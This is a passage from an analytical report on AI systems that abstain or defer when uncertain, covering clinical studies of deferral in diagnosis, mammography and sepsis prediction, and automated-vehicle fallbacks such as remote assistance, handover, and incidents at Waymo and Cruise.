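However, accuracy counts all errors equally. In 100 decisions on which the model deferred, with the disease present in half (close to the proportion in the study), clinicians without AI would make about 33 errors and clinicians who received the deferral message about 34. But those who received the message would miss 23 diseases instead of 19.5, and make 10.5 false diagnoses instead of 13.5. If a missed disease is assigned a loss of 100 and a false diagnosis a loss of 10, as in the earlier screening example, the total loss is 2,085 without AI, 2,405 with deferral and 2,415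 when clinicians see the model's wrong predictions. On these figures, deferral would be hardly better than showing the wrong predictions, although the differences in missed diagnoses are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they had to correctly answer a question about its meaning before continuing. They may have given too much weight to the diagnoses that still had a visible score, because these came to mind more easily. Or the message may have made cases seem harder and prompted slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. On a scale of 1 to 4, average difficulty ratings did rise from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with deferral.

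The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. Misreading the message would make clinicians diagnose less often, which fits the rise in missed diseases and the fall in false diagnoses. Attending only to the visible scores would have the same effect if those scores pointed to another disease. Slow thinking alone does not obviously explain why one kind of error would rise while the other fell.

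Wrong predictions seemed to mislead physician assistants and nurse practitioners more than doctors. Accuracy fell from 72% to 51% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 65% to 59% among doctors. With deferral, accuracy was 66% for the first group and 63% for doctors. The groups were too small for significance tests.

The survey was limited by its use of written cases. No patient depended on the answers, and half the participants finished all nine cases within about 20 minutes. On a ward, an unsure clinician can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might prevent a missed treatment. More training with the tool might also help. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference from the baseline, though not the difference between the two AI groups. A real deferral rule would also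 hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones than the rule used here.

In 2022, Bondi and colleagues tested deferral on a task outside medicine, in which people judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained animals. According to Jabbour and colleagues, deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI output there as well. But people answered only one yes-or-no question about each photograph, so they saw either all of the AI's input or none of it. A clinician in the hospital cases might see a high score for pneumonia beside a deferral on heart failure. The wildlife experiment could not have detected whether visible scores draw attention away from conditions whose scores are hidden.

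### Mammograms labelled only when the software is confident

Germany's PRAIM study tested an AI product with built-in abstention in actual breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The company Vara makes the software, and some of its staff were among the paper's authors. The software labels a mammogram only when its confidence is high. It tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these suspicious examinations to be clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

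The other examinations, about 39% of those in the AI group, had no label. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the software never decided a case alone.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a significant increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

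The adjustment was needed because the women were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used it to read the tagged examinations and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so about half of the reported difference comes from the correction. Eisemann and colleagues chose the method by simulation, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI showed almost no effect, as it should, so the correction is probably sound.

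Most of the gain seems to have come from cases where the software was confident. After a safety-net alert, radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 examinations and found 204 cancers. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the full adjusted difference of 1.0. However, a second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

A "normal" tag could make radiologists less watchful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate in the AI group could reflect reduced watchfulness, but radiologists recalled slightly more of these women in that group, 12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8, so they were not simply accepting the tag. The numbers of cancers are small, and the way radiologists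 chose their cases could also have affected them.

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination, 30 seconds for an unlabelled one and 99 seconds for one with a safety-net alert. A hospital would want them to divide their time this way, but the study measured reading times only in the AI group, and suspicious images probably take longer to read whatever the software shows.

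Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The software alone would have decided 56.7% of cases. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, about 1% of all cancers in the AI group, would have been missed at that screening.

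PRAIM therefore supports the product as a whole, including its tags, its alerts and its practice of leaving the mammograms in between unlabelled. To measure the effect of leaving those mammograms unlabelled, a study would have to compare the product with a version that labels every mammogram.

### An "indeterminate" result in sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and software that predicts it often raises so many false alarms that staff stop trusting it. Researchers at the University of California San Diego tried to reduce these alarms with COMPOSER, a program that can return "indeterminate" for an unfamiliar patient.

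*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains COMPOSER's method. A network condenses the patient's measurements, and the times they were taken, into a list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the list does not fit well enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise, another network calculates the risk of sepsis. A poor fit can result from an unusual patient or from missing or mistaken entries in the record.

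COMPOSER made over 6 million predictions in tests on past records. It abstained less often when an alarm was needed, returning "indeterminate" for about 8% of predictions for patients with sepsis and 20% for patients without it. In a typical test group, it abstained throughout the critical period for only about 1% of septic patients. It produced 77–85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently.

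Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest tailoring advice to the cause, such as ordering more laboratory tests when data are missing. Without such advice, an indeterminate result only means that no alarm sounds, so the system abstains without passing the case to a clinician.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two UCSD emergency departments before and after COMPOSER began sending alerts to nurses. In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital, while a statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4% without the alerts. The difference is statistically significant and corresponds to 22 more survivors.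 For just over half of the alerts, nurses replied that they would notify a doctor immediately, and these patients received antibiotics sooner.

But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no comparison group from the same months because both departments had adopted the program. It also did not assess harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics.

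The study's main weakness as evidence about abstention is that it compared the complete alert with no alert. A version that always gave a risk score might have saved as many patients, or it might have saved fewer if nurses had begun to ignore it because of extra false alarms.

A later version passes some uncertain cases to a second AI system instead of a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a COMPOSER risk score between 0.5 and 0.75 as uncertain. For these patients, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and the system ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. A score above 0.75 triggers the alarm directly.

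These uncertain patients are a different group from the indeterminate ones. Their data are similar enough to COMPOSER's training data for it to calculate a score, but the score is close to the alarm threshold. Reading their notes makes sense because the notes contain information that the score did not use.

On 754 emergency visits after the new version went live, 58.2% of its alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. Both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. Results were similar on 1,746 earlier visits. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm sounded, so some false alarms may have been useful.

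This comparison tests deferral much more directly than the mortality study, since both versions processed the same patients. It is still imperfect because the two versions also used different alarm thresholds. It measured the accuracy of the alarms, not whether the extra step saved lives.

### How the IDx-DR trial counted unreadable photographs

In 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, the retinal program IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it at ten US primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The trial had no comparison group, but it shows how much the reported accuracy of an abstaining system can depend on how researchers count the abstentions.

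Newly trained staff had up to three attempts to take good enough photographs. If these failed, the staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and had up to three more. Experts graded separate, more detailed images of 852 participants as a reference. For 33 of the 852, the program's final result was still "insufficient image quality". The trial reported the "imageability" rate of 96.1% separately and calculated accuracy only on the remaining 819 people. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program detected, was 87.2%, and specificity was 90.7%.

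Ten of the 33 people with unreadable photographs had the disease. Whether the program failed those ten depends on what happened to them next. The table uses the trial's raw counts, which differ slightly from its adjusted figures.

| Treatment of the 33 unreadable results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as referrals | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
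| Counted as "no disease" | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

If every patient without a result sees an eye specialist, the system catches slightly more disease than the trial reported, but it also causes 23 unnecessary referrals. If none do, sensitivity falls below the trial's goal of 85%. The instructions for the current product require a repeat test or a referral, but the trial did not track whether patients attended one.

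Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case calculation, with a sensitivity of 80.7%, but it covered the 40 participants who had no completed reference grading and left out the 33 with unreadable photographs. The trial therefore measured how often the program abstained but didn't test whether abstaining helped. To test that, researchers would also have needed the program's best guess on the unreadable photographs.

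The program has since spread to more than 1,000 clinics, according to a manufacturer's report cited in the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Another review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes a Dutch study of patients with type 2 diabetes in which sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The choice of reference standard can therefore matter more than the treatment of unreadable images.

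The second review also covers NaIA-RD, a Spanish tool that checks image quality and looks for disease. In a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, general practitioners who used it detected more disease while keeping specificity high. As with IDx-DR, the result applies to the whole tool, including the quality check.

### Deferral rules tested on past cases

Researchers can study deferral more cheaply using old records. They combine the AI's answers on the cases it would keep with the decisions clinicians made at the time on the rest, then calculate how the two together would have performed. This tests the abstention rule itself, but in a simulation.

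CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician, based on the model's confidence score. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in past cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the model was right 70% of the time and clinicians were right 85% of the time, while above 0.9 the model was right 97% of the time and clinicians 92%. A hospital would do best to defer cases in the lower range to clinicians and let the model decide those above 0.9.

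*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that combines a model and radiologists to judge the stage of liver scarring. The model was better than radiologists at judging early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Choosing between them case by case reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

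RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a larger simulation in breast screening, a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom of 41,469 mammography examinations from 2003 to 2018. The AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its average score for the most suspicious region. When the AI was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

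The AI rated its result as certain for about 38% of examinations. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The certainty rating separated easy from hard cases reasonably well, with an AUROC for detecting cancer of 0.96 when the result was rated certain and 0.87 when it was not. Among the results rated certain, the AI would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found at screening, an early form confined to the milk ducts.

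The model came from ScreenPoint Medical, according to *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The same company made the software in the Swedish trial, where a radiologist read every mammogram. In the Dutch simulation, more than a third of examinations would have had no human reader, and the AI alone would have decided about 19% of recalls. RSNA notes that most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. The medical news outlet AJMC quotes a narrower rule from the study's conclusion, under which the AI would act alone only on low-risk examinations it is certain about.

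Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would still have two human readers more often than other women. This may benefit them, but a programme that screens many such women would save less of its radiologists' time.

Thresholds that work on old records may also fail on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service. The new data differed enough from the old to require new thresholds. That system did not defer uncertain cases, but a similar shift would also change which cases an abstention rule passes to clinicians.

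A more basic problem is that simulations assume clinicians decide a deferred case exactly as they did when no AI was involved. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that the deferral message can change their decisions. If so, their past error rate is the wrong one to use when choosing the best threshold.

One response is to give the clinician more information. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes a system in which a language model reads medical reports and classifies those it is confident about. It passes each uncertain report to a person, with its estimate and the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders judged the 30 spinal scan reports the model was least certain about. They saw the estimate and reasons only when their first answer differed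 from the model's, and could then change their answer.

This kind of guidance can correct a person's mistake when the model is right, but the pilot's design gave no warning when both made the same mistake. It also showed people the model's opinion on the cases where that opinion was least reliable. Selective systems normally hide those predictions so that people don't rely on them.

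## What happens when an automated vehicle is unsure?

An automated car that is unsure often has only seconds to respond. It can slow down, change its plan, request remote assistance, hand control to the driver (at Level 3), or stop in a minimal risk condition. All of these responses can go wrong. In incidents since 2023, remote assistance came too late or was wrong, and one car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

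### From doubt to a safe stop

The process starts with a runtime monitor, software that checks the driving system while the vehicle is moving. It may compare an uncertainty signal with a threshold, look for disagreement between sensors, or check that the weather is still within the operational design domain (ODD). If a check fails, the least disruptive responses are to slow down or change the path, for example by giving an unidentified object more room.

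If the doubt remains, a driverless vehicle can request remote assistance. Seven US companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks contact a specialist about situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

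Motional's letter gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends an agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

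A request does not always mean that the vehicle has abstained. According to Waymo's letter, its cars also request context when they could proceed confidently, and they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

A car can also notice a hazard and respond too weakly. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo then filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it. Slowing down was the best response to a possible obstacle in the earlier motorway example, but a car needs to stop for water it cannot cross.

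### Adding road conditions to model uncertainty

A detector's confidence score can stay high in fog, so its own uncertainty signal may not be enough. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor that also uses measurements of the surroundings. The paper's example is automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out.

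One method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object, and traces the events that could lead to it. It links each event to conditions the car can measure, including light, rain, visibility and its own speed. A Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the model and its data. While the car is driving, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, along with the variance of that estimate.

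Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 90% in thick fog, but reports the same confidence in both. If the car's measurements suggest a 70% chance of thick fog, the expected detection rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 99% = 92.7%. A monitor that requires at least 95% would slow or stop the car, even though the detector's reported confidence has not changed.

The method needs well-chosen limits for each condition. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs by training a decision tree on simulated drives, but some of the resulting rules conflict. With the same light, visibility and sun angle, a car at 60 km/h in dry weather is inside the ODD under one rule and outside it under another. Engineers would have to settle such conflicts before a car could act on the rules. The network also covers only the conditions its designers listed, so a car on a dry, bright road may still meet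 one they left out, such as a lane closure.

### A simpler controller that can take over

Another approach is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It pairs the main driving software with a simpler controller that engineers can verify. The main software drives the vehicle, and the simpler controller overrides it when a planned action would break a safety rule.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to obstacle detection. Their safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm instead of machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x when

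y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it would detect anything at least 0.7 metres tall at 50 metres, but only things at least 1.2 metres tall at 100 metres. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

In an earlier version, the safety layer could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, which is often unnecessary. The new version first sends the machine-learning layer the constraint its plan broke and requests another plan. The car follows the second plan if it passes the check; otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action. A car can therefore steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in traffic.

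Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints under three assumptions: the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the car is within the conditions for which the safety layer is valid. The proof doesn't apply if any of these assumptions is false. For example, there may be no safe action if a lorry is following too closely for the car to brake safely.

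This design needs no uncertainty signal, so it can catch an obstacle that the main software confidently missed. But the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. The safety layer could not detect that a school bus has its lights flashing or that a clear lane is closed to traffic.

### How quickly and how well do Level 3 drivers take over?

At Level 3, the car can hand control to the person in the driver's seat, who may be reading or watching a film. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, most of them in simulators, found that drivers took over in about three seconds on average. They were faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a device or looking away from the road.

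A system also has to allow for the drivers who are slowest to take over. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control on a motorway in non-urgent situations. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 700 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they are ready to drive well. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position. A car that treats the handover as complete when it detects hands on the wheel may therefore give control to someone who does not yet understand the situation.

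These studies are old, but drivers' reactions have probably changed much less than the software has. The use of simulators is a bigger limitation, because participants know they are in an experiment and cannot get hurt, and few of them have spent months with a system that almost never requests help. A Level 3 car still needs a fallback for a driver who does not respond, as UN rules for such systems require.

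### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle. One resident saw five of them crowding the junction outside his home.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the outage also caused a spike in requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies, which added to congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told cars to pull over, and sent them back to their depots in waves.

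Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He told Fortune that Waymo could not support so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He also pointed out that thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

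The two accounts describe the same mechanism. Waymo emphasises the exceptional scale of the outage, but Koopman's criticism is persuasive because power cuts are foreseeable and the cars already had a rule for dark signals. The rule for requesting confirmation may have been sensible for a single car at a broken light, but it failed when the outage made many cars send requests at once.

Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen the delays caused by the staff shortage. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could leave an agent helping a car that had no room to move. Freeing the car at the front first might release several behind it.

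Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but it also removes some human checks. The effect on safety depends on how often those confirmations had changed what a car did. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the checks added little but delay. The figure of 7,000 crossings is not enough to tell, because it does not include how many cars waited, how long they waited, or how many needed the answer.

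### How many agents does a fleet need?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Waymo keeps the rate of requests confidential, but if we assume that each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes one minute, the fleet would send 50 requests a minute and keep 50 agents busy on average. If requests arrived at random, fewer than 1% of them would have to wait, but a fivefold surge in requests would need 250 agents.

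The average handling time makes a large difference:

| Time per request | Agents busy normally | Agents needed in a fivefold surge |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 30 seconds | 25 | 125 |
| 1 minute | 50 | 250 |

The 70 agents could just about manage the surge at 15 seconds per request, but not at one minute. If every car stopped until it got an answer, agents taking one minute per request would release 70 cars a minute. Each car drives for an average of 12 minutes between requests during the surge, so only about 70 × 12 = 840 cars would be moving once the queue stopped growing. The other 2,160 would be stopped, waiting an average of about 30 minutes for an agent to take up their request. About 1,200 cars would already be stopped after the first ten minutes.

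A real power cut affects the cars in one city rather than the whole fleet, but requests per car can rise much more than fivefold when the traffic lights are out at every junction. If 500 cars each sent a request every two minutes, they alone would occupy 250 agents.

The assumed normal rate of one request per vehicle-hour is plausible but uncertain. Waymo's vehicles drove about four million miles a week, so that rate would mean one request every eight miles. In 2023, its former competitor Cruise told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance every four to five miles. Waymo says that its rate per mile has fallen substantially and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. If staffing stays the same, Waymo needs the rate to keep falling. At one request per hour, the 4,488 vehicles in its November 2026 recalls would occupy 75 agents.

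Hiring enough staff to answer cars' requests for help in the busiest hour of the year would be expensive, because most of them would usually be idle. A company can instead take cars off the road early, or give each request a time limit after which the car pulls over or follows a cautious default rule. These measures work only if the car can reach a safe place without help.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

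In their letters, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox describe different ways of arranging remote assistance. The one-way delays in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarises the letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Can staff move the vehicle remotely? | If help or the connection fails | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
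|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre | Withheld |
| May Mobility | No | Withheld | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Moves to a safe position or stays there | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | Comes to a safe state | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | Only a short move at 2 mph, so far used only in training | Finds a place to pull over | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
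| Zoox | No | Can pull over by itself | At worst 333 |

Zoox has the clearest answer to the problem in San Francisco. It monitors how busy its agents are and can respond by adding staff, transferring requests to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis available. The letter gives no threshold for reducing the fleet, so it is hard to judge whether Zoox would act quickly enough.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Citing commercial confidentiality, Waymo also withheld the number of vehicles per agent, its written procedures, and any list of crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. It argues that the raw number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most of them without an answer. That is a reasonable objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish the number still open after, say, 10 or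 30 seconds, which would show how often its cars depend on a person.

Motional was more open about the causes. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles, but better lane changing and avoidance have since cut that share to about 6%. Because these figures are shares of sessions, they do not show whether the cars now need less help overall. Motional also reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, although its cars typically still have a supervisor on board.

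Markey's office treats transmission delay as a serious risk and notes research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In its report, the office acknowledges that no research has set such a limit for remote assistance, in which the car does the driving. The time an agent takes to answer probably matters more. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but almost 140 metres in ten seconds. Waymo gives its average response time only as "a matter of seconds", and an average would not show delays like those that evening in San Francisco.

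### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came too late, but in the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, described earlier, the answer was wrong. The remote agent replied "No" to the car's prompt about the school bus's signals, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. His office also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent out-of-date information. That seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus had its stop arms out both when the car stopped and when it drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake.

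A car can reject a bad path from an agent more easily than a bad answer. If the agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist. But in Austin the car had requested information because it was unsure about the signals, so it had less basis for overruling the reply.

Even so, the car should not discard its own evidence because of one reply. Suppose it estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. A "No" is then 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on. The probability that they are on falls from 90% to 32% (from odds of 9:1 to 9:19). If the car had started at 50%, the probability would still be 5%. Since children may be crossing, the car should stay where it is in the first case and probably in the second. It could request a second opinion while it waited, which would cause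 a short delay.

Waymo already had a related problem with school buses. In December 2025, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA because cars that had stopped for a bus could start moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The affected cars had received new software by then, a month before the Austin incident. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed the fix.

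A November 2026 recall concerns a similar weakness. A Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. In both recalls, cars that had stopped correctly did not always stay stopped. Developers therefore have to test the rule for ending an abstention as carefully as the rule for starting one, so that a car does not, for example, start moving just because it has lost sight of the officer.

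### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known failure of a fallback manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

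Cruise said in its recall filing the following month that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Leaving the lane may be sensible after a side impact, since a damaged car in traffic is a hazard to others, but a car that has run over a person should stay where it is. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

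The car carried out a fallback manoeuvre, but it chose that manoeuvre because it had misclassified the crash. A better uncertainty signal would have helped only if it had revealed doubt about the type of crash. A more cautious rule would compare the possible harms. If moving would do 1,000 units of harm to a person under the car, and blocking the lane would do 1 unit, the car should stay put when the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.1%.

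The same issue affects current designs. Waymo's letter states that its cars alert agents within about 100 milliseconds to confirm a collision, and that they pull over with or without this confirmation. Not waiting for an answer avoids the delays seen in San Francisco. But the car then needs a reliable way to make sure no one is trapped before it moves, because an agent may not have looked at the cameras yet.

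### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The cars in San Francisco and Austin at least detected that they might need help, but in Waymo's freeway incidents, cars may have driven past one of their limits without detecting it. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway service and recalled the cars that use its fifth-generation driving system.

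A software update to help the cars detect and avoid freeway construction zones began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the recall record. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car briefly used the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

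California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted its freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes, this time covering both the fifth and sixth generations of its system. The company is still working on a fix and reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

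The cause of the autumn incidents is less clear. Waymo has described only "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. For the spring incidents, American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) cites NHTSA's explanation that the cars either failed to detect the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

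Only the first explanation is a failure to recognise a limit. If it is correct, adding more remote agents would make no difference, because the cars would not contact them. Under the second explanation, the car may have detected the closure but ranked it below another danger. The fault would then lie in how the software weighs options, and a more sensitive monitor might not help.

To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need each car's record of what it detected, how uncertain it was, and whether it sent a request. The attempt to pass the police could fit either one, because the car may have misclassified a rolling roadblock as ordinary slow traffic, or identified it correctly and responded wrongly. The evidence is strong that the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes even after a fix, but it is therefore weaker that they registered no uncertainty when they did.

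The freeway ban works whichever explanation is right. A car can check on a map whether a route includes a freeway, so avoiding freeways requires no judgement about signs, cones or police vehicles. But the ban also keeps the cars off every stretch of freeway they could have driven safely. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

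## What do medical regulators expect of a system that abstains?

The US, the EU and the UK have no general rule that medical AI must abstain on uncertain cases or have a validated uncertainty signal. Their regulators mostly want evidence relevant to abstention, such as how the manufacturer set a threshold and how well clinicians perform with the device. The US state of Utah sets the most specific terms, allowing AI to renew prescriptions only if it refers specified types of cases to a doctor. These terms bind only companies that have signed an agreement with the state.

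Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers. Guidance explains how a regulator thinks manufacturers can comply, but they may choose another way that satisfies the law. Technical standards such as ISO 14971 are voluntary, though following one is often the easiest way to show compliance.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The fullest US account is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft with nonbinding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit when they apply to market an AI-enabled device. The agency's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have issued the final version.

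| Subject | What the FDA recommends | What remains open for an abstaining system |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of outputs | Studies of how much results vary on repetition | Whether a score can pick out single wrong answers |
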